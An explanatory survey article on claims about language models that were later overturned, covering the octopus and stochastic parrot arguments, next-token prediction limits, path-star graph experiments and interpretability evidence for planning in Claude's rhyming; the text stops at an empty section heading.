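# Claims about language models that were dismissed and later accepted, or accepted and later dismissed

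## What counts as a claim about language models being overturned?

A language model is a neural network that learns from text to assign a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT on these models. Since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers and commentators have made public claims, often very firm ones, about what these systems are and what they cannot do. Several of those claims have since lost most of their supporters, as have some confident claims about what the models can do. A flip happens when most specialists come to accept a claim that most of them once dismissed, or the reverse. Flips are hard to identify because both the models and the tests change from year to year.

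### How developers train a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number attached, its weight. Training adjusts the weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the network works through a very large body of text and code, often trillions of words, and at each position it computes

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

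the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it. Where the true next token got a low probability, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to raise it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of "To be or not to", after which a trained model might put the highest probability on "be". To produce text, the model adds a likely token to the end of what it has and runs again on the longer sequence.

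Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers correct this in post-training by training the model further on sample prompts and responses, then rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer. For mathematics and code, they can also reward demonstrably correct answers without a human rater. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, calls this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

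This kind of reinforcement learning also produces reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. The Report gives two responses to a riddle about something that is dark as night, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and explains that a sugar cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rejects the pencil and the candle because drowning doesn't fit either, and answers "coffee bean". According to the Report, earlier improvements came mostly from making models larger, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. A claim about "language models" made in 2021 is therefore about rather different systems from the same claim made in 2026.

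### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers have used four kinds of evidence in these disputes. They have used all four to test whether a language model has learned that a plural subject takes a plural verb.

Some people argue from a model's design or training data before looking at any trained model. Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that a statistical model could rate "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order as equally remote from English, although only the first is grammatical. Many linguists concluded from arguments like this that no system could learn grammar from word statistics. Arguments from design are strongest when they are proofs. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. But they also showed that each extra token the model writes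 before answering increases what it can compute in theory, so a limit on models that answer at once may not apply to a reasoning model. Such a proof rules something out under stated conditions. It doesn't establish what a particular training run has produced, and it doesn't justify what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a system pretrained to predict tokens does nothing else.

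Behavioural tests examine a model's outputs. One such test gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probability of "are" with that of "is". The singular "cabinet" is included to catch a model that simply matches the verb to the nearest noun. Good results on many such items are evidence that the model tracks sentence structure, but they don't show how it does so. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, point out that two models can compute identical outputs in radically different ways, one by a general rule and the other by a brittle shortcut. Controlling the training data helps distinguish these possibilities. Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained models only on text in which subject and verb were adjacent, and the models still got agreement right in new sentences where many words separated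 the two. Bad results are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Barez and colleagues put it, behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information out of a model's internal activity, such as whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. If the probe reads it accurately, the information is there, but the model may not use it, since networks carry leftovers from earlier processing. A powerful enough probe can also learn the task itself by picking up noise or a correlated feature. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting that score from its score on the real ones. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones would have found very little. A low score doesn't prove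 that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple for the way the model stores it.

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers intervene: they change the internal activity and watch the output. Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about grammatical number from a model's activity, and its verb agreement got worse. The arithmetic of a basic erasure is short. Internal activity at one point in the network is a list of numbers, a vector h, and a linear probe supplies a direction w along which singular and plural differ. Subtracting the part of h that lies along w,

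h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w,

leaves a state in which that probe finds nothing to read. If the model then fails at agreement and little else, the information was doing the work. The reverse result is harder to interpret, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Erasure can also damage neighbouring information, and an effect in one model may not carry over to another.

Interventions give the best evidence on whether a model uses a given piece of information, but they are narrow. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for tracing a model's internal circuits explain a single output token, whereas public claims tend to be about something as broad as reasoning.

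### Performance and competence

Most of the public argument rests on behavioural tests, which mislead in two directions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material but panic and fail.

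A model can score well on a test without having the ability being tested if the questions, or close copies of them, appear in its training data, a problem researchers call contamination. A model can also score well by relying on shallow cues. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) describes tests of whether one sentence implies another, on which a model may do well just by relying on the words the two sentences share. When the shared words are removed, its score can fall to chance.

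When a model fails at a task it can do, the reason is often elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing time that testers use to bring out its abilities. Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added "Let's think step by step" before each answer and changed nothing else. The same model's accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Computing time and the software that testers wrap around a model have a similar effect, which is why *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents its results as a conservative lower bound.

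Comparisons with people go wrong in the same way. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) found that humans beat language models at verb agreement in deeply nested sentences. Lampinen (2023) noticed that the humans, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the humans or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the humans had seen.

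Scores on SWE-bench Verified could understate or overstate a model's coding ability. The benchmark consists of 500 real programming problems, with hidden tests to check each fix, and the industry used it as a standard measure of coding ability from August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, a sixth of the benchmark. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct fixes failed. But every leading model that OpenAI checked for contamination could reproduce some of the official fixes or problem texts from memory, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible.

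OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because they reject correct work and others because they accept incomplete work, and it retracts the recommendation.

The distinction between performance and competence can be abused, because someone determined to defend a model's competence can blame any failure on the test. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sets a reasonable standard: the proposed explanation must account for the failure better than a lack of the ability would. A dispute about analogies shows how this standard applies. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that models match or surpass average people at letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?).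 Lewis and Mitchell (2024) shuffled the alphabet, saw performance drop, and concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a programming tool. That reply can at least be tested by supplying the tool and checking whether the score recovers.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers studying language models use the distinction almost entirely to explain successes away. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the resulting error anthropodenial, a word borrowed from the primatologist Frans de Waal. It means overlooking an ability because it does not take a recognisably human form, and it is the opposite of anthropomorphism.

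### Three ways a claim can flip

New evidence about the same models can overturn a claim. Anyone who concluded from the 17.7% that Kojima's model could not do multi-step arithmetic was wrong at the time, and a better prompt showed it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which the researchers withdrew their own main negative result. They had found that further training lowered models' scores on commonsense questions by 3.0 percentage points, and the loss appeared in all 12 versions they trained. When they asked the same 300 questions again but allowed only a letter as the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The letter-only format did not work for every task, though. On logic questions it lowered the base model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. New evidence can also overturn a claim that a model has an ability, as it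 does when researchers discover contamination.

A second possibility is that the models change, but the claim was worded to cover all language models, including those not yet built. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists mathematics problems that require novel insight among the things that most experts agree current systems cannot solve. If a later model solves one, that statement is still accurate as a description of early 2026, but the unqualified claim "language models cannot find new mathematics" is refuted. People who made the unqualified claim sometimes say afterwards that they meant only the models of the time. Readers can judge that defence by the reasons given for the original claim. Test scores from one year support a claim about that year's models, but an argument that no network trained on text could ever do the task also covers future models, so one later model can refute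 it.

The meaning of a word may also shift, in which case nothing was refuted. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, starts from William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to its north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about who stood where. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. His test is to ban the word and see whether the parties can still find something to disagree about.

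When general opinion shifts from "language models do not plan" to "they do," people may only have changed how they use the word "plan." One way to check is to restate the dispute without that word. One researcher might say that a model's internal activity at the start of a line of verse already contains the rhyme that will end it. Another might say that the model, given a formal puzzle about stacking blocks, produces sequences of moves that break the rules. Both can be right, and if each accepts the other's finding, their dispute over whether models plan was about the word. If they still disagree about what the internal activity contains, or about how often the moves are legal, an experiment could settle the disagreement. Chalmers stresses that many disputes are partly verbal and partly real. He also describes verbal agreement, in which people accept the same sentence but mean different things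 by it, so a new consensus that models "understand" needs the same check as the old consensus that they do not.

A reader can restate an old claim as a prediction about which models would fail, on which task and with what help. If a model later produced a result that the claim ruled out, the claim was overturned. The model's age shows whether the claim had been false all along or became false only later. If nobody can name a result that the claim ruled out, no experiment could have overturned it, though opinion about it may still change, and surveys of researchers can measure that.

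The best-known claims since 2020 are deflationary, meaning that they reduce a model's apparent ability to something simpler. These are the claims that language models only predict the next word, cannot plan, have no internal model of the world, and cannot reason or find new mathematics, and that their sudden gains in ability are an illusion created by how ability is measured. Other claims were that models had acquired some ability, and specialists accepted these for a time and then gave them up.

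## Are language models only predicting the next word?

The claim that a language model only predicts the next word can mean that developers trained it to do this, that it writes one token at a time, or that nothing more sophisticated happens inside it. The first is true of pretraining but leaves out post-training, so it is incomplete for any chatbot. The second is true of nearly all current models, but chess players also make one move at a time, and that doesn't show how far ahead they looked. Public arguments mostly rest on the third, which the other two don't establish.

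It is easy to go from describing how a language model was trained to making a claim about everything it does. The Actuaries Institute's *The Rise of Stochastic Parrots*, an explainer for Australian actuaries, calls a large language model "simply a statistical model trained to predict strings of text" and then adds "That's all." The first statement fairly describes pretraining, but "That's all" is a claim about everything the trained network does, and it needs separate evidence.

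### The octopus argument

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, made the most careful early case against language models. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020, they argued that a system trained only on text has no way, even in principle, to learn what the text means.

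Their argument depends on its definitions. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a file. Meaning is a relation between expressions and the intents that people use them to convey, which they write as a set of pairs (e, i):

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents. To understand an expression e is to recover the intent i behind it. Intents concern things outside language: someone who says "Open the window!" wants something done to a window. The words may also leave a lot for the listener to work out. A photographer who asks a sitter to "do a Napoleon" wants a hand inside the coat. A language model's training text supplies the e of each pair and never the i, so Bender and Koller conclude that the model cannot learn M.

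They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will respond to almost anything A writes. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked for B. The octopus can't build one because it has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it recalls that B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" and sends that. A is satisfied, but only because A reads intent into the reply. Later, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer.

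Bender and Koller tested the bear question on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. One of its answers was to hit the bear with a stick and run to the store. This failure fit their argument, but it came from one small model, and the argument was meant to apply to every model of its kind, regardless of size.

Some colleagues objected that a big enough body of text might be enough to learn meaning from. Bender and Koller replied that no amount of listening would be enough for the octopus. People keep forming new intents, so an octopus without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That reply assumes that a system without meaning in their sense can only use memorised replies. Millière and Buckner cite work showing that language models memorise some training passages word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is bounded and they also produce text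 found nowhere in their training data. Language models therefore don't respond to new messages only by looking up old replies.

In Bender and Koller's second thought experiment, a model trained on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, with no sample inputs or outputs, is asked to run a program. They call the test ridiculous and say that is the point, since nothing in the training data shows what running a program does. Colleagues pointed out that GitHub is full of unit tests, short pieces of code that state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted this, but said that a human developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret the tests. This seems to be the weakest step in the paper, because the expected result in a unit test is itself text, so a model trained to predict text already scores better if it can work out what the code returns.

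"Climbing towards NLU", the 2020 paper that introduced the octopus argument, defines a language model narrowly, as a system trained *only* to predict strings. It states that the argument does not apply to systems trained on data that add something to linguistic form, such as reading-comprehension exercises that mark how one passage relates to another. Post-training on human ratings or checked answers arguably adds something too. Taken strictly, then, the octopus argument applies to base models but not to the chatbots that people have used since 2022.

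Whether the argument succeeds even for base models depends on a theory of meaning. Millière and Buckner describe two replies from philosophy. The first draws on Saul Kripke, who held that a speaker can refer to a person while knowing almost nothing about them, because a chain of earlier uses connects the name to its bearer. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that a model's words could inherit such connections from the people who wrote its training text. But Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous one did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. The second reply, from Piantadosi and Hill (2022), starts from terms like "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", which are meaningful although there is nothing to point at. They argue that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and text contains a lot of information about those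 relations. Critics answer that statistical correlations may only simulate them. Much of this dispute is verbal in Chalmers's sense, because the training data obviously lack meaning if "meaning" is defined as a link to intents, but may not lack it on other definitions.

Bender and Koller's paper contains a prediction that can be tested without a theory of meaning. In an appendix, they gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and collected five continuations. Four gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". GPT-3, which OpenAI trained only on next-token prediction and released the same year as the paper, added two-digit numbers almost without error when its prompt included a few examples.

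Bender and Koller were more guarded about translation. Researchers were then building translation systems trained only on separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs. If such systems matched ordinary ones, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Under the second interpretation, the result would not count against their claim about meaning, but readers could no longer use that claim to predict what models will fail to do.

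### The stochastic parrot

Bender's better-known phrase, "stochastic parrots", appeared the next year in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper was mostly about prejudice in text collected from the web, datasets too large for anyone to document, and research effort spent on beating benchmarks. Her co-authors Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led work on AI ethics at Google. According to VentureBeat's *With GPT-4, dangers of ‘Stochastic Parrots’ remain, say researchers*, the paper led to Google firing both.

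"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that the coherence readers find in a language model's text is partly their own contribution. People who talk to each other keep track of what the other person believes and intends, and when they read a stranger's text, they build a rough picture of the author in the same way. Fluent text from a machine sets off the same habit. According to the paper, the machine's text is not "grounded in" an intent to communicate, "any model of the world" or a picture of what the reader is thinking. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance).

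Millière and Buckner point out that the parrots paper, like the octopus paper, was mainly about meaning and not rote copying. But "stitching together sequences" that the system has observed does sound like copying, and many readers took it that way. An article in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, cites the parrots paper just after saying that writing one word at a time counts against a model producing new ideas. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, which calls its own account "overly simplistic yet defensible", describes the model as recording each wrong guess in a "statistical word ledger", a little database. A trained network contains no such ledger, and no ledger could cover all the text the network deals with. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible passages of just 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe,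 so a predictor that does well on new text has to generalise.

Both sides soon used the phrase as a slogan. Four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, its chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", which *Linguist vs Chatbots* recounts from a magazine profile of Bender. In the profile, Elizabeth Weil also retold the octopus story for a general audience and gave Bender's view that people are not parrots and do not *just* spit out words by probability. Using "just" here is again a claim about what else goes on inside.

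Bender has used the phrase alongside testable claims. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in which she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking it a question to consulting a Magic 8 ball. A Magic 8 ball's answers have no connection with the question, and such answers to arithmetic word problems would almost never be right. Kojima's model solved most of the ones it was given once the prompt asked for steps. Bender has a point about base models if she means only that pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is true, but the Magic 8 ball comparison is a much stronger claim.

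### Can anyone disprove a metaphor?

Bender and Mitchell both returned to the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2026. In a Medium post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, Bender says that nobody can disprove it because it was never an argument or an empirical hypothesis. In her post, *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*, Mitchell says that the phrase described language models, not AI in general. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* reports that she excludes larger "AI systems" from the description and defends the phrase as a guard against treating machines as people.

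Bender is right that a two-word label is neither true nor false, but the sentences around it describe what a language model is and what its text lacks. One of the things they deny, a model of the world, is something researchers can look for with probes and interventions, as they have in models trained on records of board games. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) also appeals to evidence. Earlier in the paper, it says that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models score well on tests of it, and that careful changes to the test data can show this. Bender and Koller had described one such result. BERT, a Google model, did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but its score fell to chance when Niven and Kao (2019) added negated copies of the items so that particular words no longer gave the answer away. This is a good experiment that supports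 an empirical claim about BERT.

A defender could say that the passage is only about what the text is "grounded in", and that a network might represent the world without any intent to tell a reader about it. This fits the paper's stated reason, which is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and that the machine can't do so. That reason gives some support for denying communicative intent or a picture of the reader, but it has little bearing on whether the network has a model of the world. The claim about a world model therefore has the least support of the three, although researchers could test it most directly.

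Mitchell's reply fits the wording better, because the 2021 passage refers to language models throughout. But it also greatly narrows what the phrase covers. If a chatbot with post-training, search and other software counts as an AI system, the phrase doesn't settle what that chatbot can do, which is what people usually want to know when they quote it. In March 2023 the paper's authors told VentureBeat that its warnings applied to GPT-4, although a warning about harms can apply to a new system even when a description of the mechanism doesn't. Bender herself avoids the broader term "AI". In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia-style article, Bender (2026) writes that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and classifies language models as machines that generate synthetic media.

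Sympathetic readers disagree about whether to keep the phrase "stochastic parrot". Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the 2021 passage, calls it an increasingly contested analogy. In an earlier public exchange with Bender, reprinted in *On Flocks*, he said he avoids it because it attracts many people who object that models don't work that way, and because other metaphors are available. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* treats the critique as refuted on some readings and valid on others, which seems right. The warning that people read intent into fluent text still holds, but the passage's word "haphazardly" is hard to defend for systems that reliably solve new problems.

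### What the chain rule allows

The idea that writing word by word must limit what a system can write conflicts with an elementary rule of probability. For any text of n tokens,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The left side is the probability of the whole text. Each factor on the right is the probability of one token given the tokens before it, which is what a language model computes. Suppose a source produces only three texts: "an owl slept" with probability 0.2, "an owl woke" with 0.1 and "a cat slept" with 0.7. A predictor that matches the source gives "an" a probability of 0.3, then "owl" a probability of 1, then "slept" a probability of 2/3. The product is 0.2, the source's probability for "an owl slept".

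Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) state formally in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that for every distribution over sequences, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly when generating one token at a time. This applies to text from any source, including a person who plans every paragraph before writing it. If mathematicians sometimes write proofs that contain new ideas, a predictor that matches their writing sometimes does too. So the argument in *Communications of the ACM* that building output one word at a time counts against new ideas doesn't work on its own.

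The toy example also shows why an exact predictor has to look ahead. The 0.3 for "an" is the total probability of every text that begins that way, so the predictor has to take account of the owl before it writes "an". Real texts have far too many continuations to list, so a network that predicts them well needs a shorter way to calculate the same sum. Experiments on rhyming verse have since looked for this kind of preparation inside trained models. There is also no limit to how hard the next token can be to predict. If a document prints a long number, an equals sign and then the number's prime factors, predicting the token after the equals sign means factoring the number.

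All of this is about what some predictor could do. An actual network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and Merrill and Sabharwal proved that this rules out some problems unless the model can write intermediate steps. Training also has to find the right weights, and the chain rule doesn't guarantee that it will.

The best-known objection is that errors accumulate. If a model has a small chance ε of going wrong at each token, and any mistake ruins the answer, it gets through L tokens with probability of about (1 − ε)ᴸ. At one error in a hundred, a 200-token answer has no errors only about 13% of the time. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, is the argument's best-known proponent. Bachmann and Nagarajan don't dispute the arithmetic, but they note that it assumes the model is already an accurate next-token predictor. A system that is right 99% of the time at each step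 may well have learned a good plan, and software that checks its work and backtracks could recover it. Reasoning models do some of this themselves when they reject a failed answer and try another.

### The redescription fallacy and post-training

Millière and Buckner, who name the fallacy, find two mistakes in the inference from "pretrained to predict tokens" to "does nothing but predict tokens". The first is to treat the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what it does. They cite Grzankowski and colleagues (2025), who draw an analogy with natural selection. Selection favours traits that leave more descendants, but saying that an eagle only reproduces doesn't explain its eye. Similarly, a network trained to predict text may develop mechanisms for translating or solving equations, because they make much of the text easier to predict. Researchers have to examine a given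 network to find out whether it has.

The second mistake is to ignore post-training. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights to make this sum as large as possible over human-written text:

Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Reinforcement learning uses a different score. The model writes a whole answer to a prompt, a rater or an automatic checker assigns the answer a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the average reward over the answers the model writes. A correct proof gets the same reward whether or not a person would have written it that way. The network still produces a probability for each token, but these probabilities determine what the model will write. They no longer estimate what comes next in an existing text, and for a reasoning model working on a new problem, there is no such text.

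Post-training may also matter for the octopus argument. Butlin (2021) doubted that next-token prediction could give a network's internal states the function of tracking things in the world, since the objective rewards only a match with text. Mollo and Millière (2025) argue that post-training on human preferences can give them this function, because people may prefer an answer because it is factually correct.

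Avoiding the fallacy does not establish that a model can reason or understand anything. Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who accepts that models generalise but thinks they do so only near their training examples, by interpolating between them. This sceptic can cite models that solve advanced mathematics problems but get wrong whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. The sceptic's claim is about trained models, so experiments can settle it but appeals to the training objective cannot.

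### A task that next-token training fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan make the strongest technical case that the objective does limit models. They set aside the errors that models make while generating text, and found a simple puzzle on which training to predict the next token doesn't produce a good next-token predictor.

The puzzle uses a "path-star" graph, in which several separate arms lead out from one central node. Take three arms:

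5 → 12 → 31 → 8

5 → 40 → 7 → 22

5 → 19 → 3 → 64

The input lists the nine connections in shuffled order (31→8, 5→19, 40→7 and so on), followed by the start, 5, and a goal, say 22. The model has to write the path between them: 5, 40, 7, 22. Working forwards, it would have to follow all three arms to find the one that reaches 22. Working backwards is much easier, because only one connection leads to 22, from 7, and only one leads to 7, from 40, which is next to the start. The model then writes the path in forward order.

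Training normally uses teacher forcing, in which the network receives the correct answer so far at each position, regardless of what it would have written. When it has to predict the third node, it already has 5 and 40, so it can search the list for the connection that starts at 40 and copy the other end. It can find the fourth node the same way, and neither step requires using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but actually stopped tapping its hoof when its trainer gave an involuntary cue.

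The cheat doesn't help with the remaining step, the first one out of the centre, from 5 to 40. To get it right, the network has to chain several backward look-ups, but once it has learned the cheat, predicting the other nodes no longer trains it to do any of them. A partly correct chain doesn't improve the prediction, because one wrong look-up leads to an arbitrary node. If the network had ten possible operations at each of five steps, only one of the 100,000 combinations would work. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under stated assumptions, that the time needed to learn such a task grows exponentially with the number of steps.

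The experiments came out as the researchers predicted. They trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba, a model with a different design, on 200,000 example graphs. The models fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of exactly the same shape, they did no better than picking an arm at random, so with three arms they were right about a third of the time. Training the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data didn't help. To confirm the cause, the researchers supplied a random first step. In the example above, that would mean starting the model at 19 when the goal is 22. The models followed the wrong arm to its end in nearly every case.

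Two changes to training support the diagnosis. In the first, the researchers replaced the answer in the model's input with a row of identical placeholder tokens, so the model had to produce every node from the graph alone. On most graphs the models then couldn't fit even the training data, but on some of the easier ones they learned the task and did well on new graphs. In the second, the researchers kept teacher forcing but asked for the path in reverse, from goal to start. Each step was then a single look-up, and even models trained from scratch solved the puzzle.

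The reversed version is still next-token prediction, which complicates the paper's conclusion. Next-token prediction fails when the first token of the answer depends on work the model has no chance to write down. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge something similar when they explain why their result doesn't conflict with earlier proofs that worked steps make hard tasks learnable. Their models needed the reversed path as an intermediate step before the first node, which the training data didn't provide but a reasoning model can write out.

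They conjecture that the problem extends well beyond puzzles, but say this would be hard to test. For example, a novelist may have to decide on a backstory before writing the opening conflict, and then use that backstory to resolve it. A model trained on finished novels might learn to write resolutions that follow from the preceding pages without learning to set them up, and so produce arbitrary conflicts with contrived endings.

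Later work confirmed the failure but drew narrower conclusions from it. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) notes that the placeholder method did not work consistently, and shows that a decoder-only transformer, the left-to-right kind behind most chatbots, can in principle represent a solution. It was still unclear whether ordinary training could find that solution. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) traces the failure to excess supervision, in which nearly all of the training signal goes to easy tokens and the model has only one token from which to learn the search. Several changes to the training set-up made the task learnable for decoder-only models. The puzzle's simplicity was part of the difficulty, because a task with only one real decision can't be broken into smaller ones that a network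 could learn along the way.

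## Do models prepare later words while writing earlier ones?

A perfect next-token predictor has to look ahead, but a trained network might get by without doing so. Anthropic studied how one of its Claude models writes rhymes, and later said it had initially guessed that the model wrote "word-by-word without much forethought".

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end on a particular sound. A model could write a sensible line and look for a rhyme only at the last word, when there may no longer be one that fits, or it could choose the rhyme first and write the line to lead up to it. Either method can produce a good couplet, so researchers can't tell from the finished poem which one the model used. But they know in advance where the rhyme will fall, so they can search the model's internal activity for signs of it before the line begins.

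### The carrot and the rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time, to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." Haiku wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers then tried to trace where "rabbit" came from.

A network's units are hard to interpret because each one has many unrelated roles. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate part of Haiku with 30 million substitute units, which they call features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. Tracing how these features influence each other gives a rough wiring diagram for a single output.

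The researchers found important activity on the newline token, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later promoted that word at the end of the line. The researchers had expected features for the rhyme and features for the meaning to combine only at the last word.

This diagram describes the imitation network, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed the activity inside Haiku. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" from another poem, they could make the line end in "green". The same change had no effect when made at any other token they tried.

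The change to "habit" also altered the middle of the line. In the original, the "rabbit" features activated features that prepare a comparison, which led to "like a starving". With "rabbit" suppressed, the comparison disappeared. The planned ending had therefore influenced the words before it, which could not have happened if the model chose the ending only when it got there.

The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "rabbit" injected it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." Neither injected word had to rhyme, so the intervention was strong enough to override the rhyme scheme. One of the paper's printed successes ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the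 features represent the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may have written the others without planning, or the imitation network may have missed the relevant features. They say that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from those successes. The method takes attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, as given, so it doesn't explain why the model used information from one earlier word and not another.

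*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) adds that the evidence rests on a few persuasive examples, and that outsiders cannot reproduce it because Haiku is a closed model. The paper also notes that the analysis skipped the last word of the first line, where the rhyme sound comes from. The experiment still shows that one model sometimes chose a rhyme before starting the line, but it gives no good estimate of how often that happens.

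### What counts as look-ahead

A network may hold information that becomes useful later without having prepared it for that purpose. Wu and colleagues (2024) call such information "breadcrumbs": the network computes something because it helps with the next token, and it happens to help with a later one too. To exclude such cases, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions. Suppose the input has n tokens and the model holds an internal representation of some future token t. The model is planning only if

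1. the representation causes it to write t at position n + k, where k > 1, and
2. the representation also causes it to write earlier words that make t fit.

They call the first condition forward planning and the second backward planning. For example, a model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would meet the first condition but not the second, because "is" would probably have come next whatever the capital was.

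In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) test for planning by finding a feature that points towards a word the model has not written yet, then suppressing it. They count the feature as planning only if the next token changes, at least one token between it and the target word changes, and the target word disappears. If suppressing the feature works only immediately before the target word, they classify the case as improvisation. They discard cases where the output becomes nonsense, since almost any damage to a network can remove a word.

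### Why a successful probe is not enough

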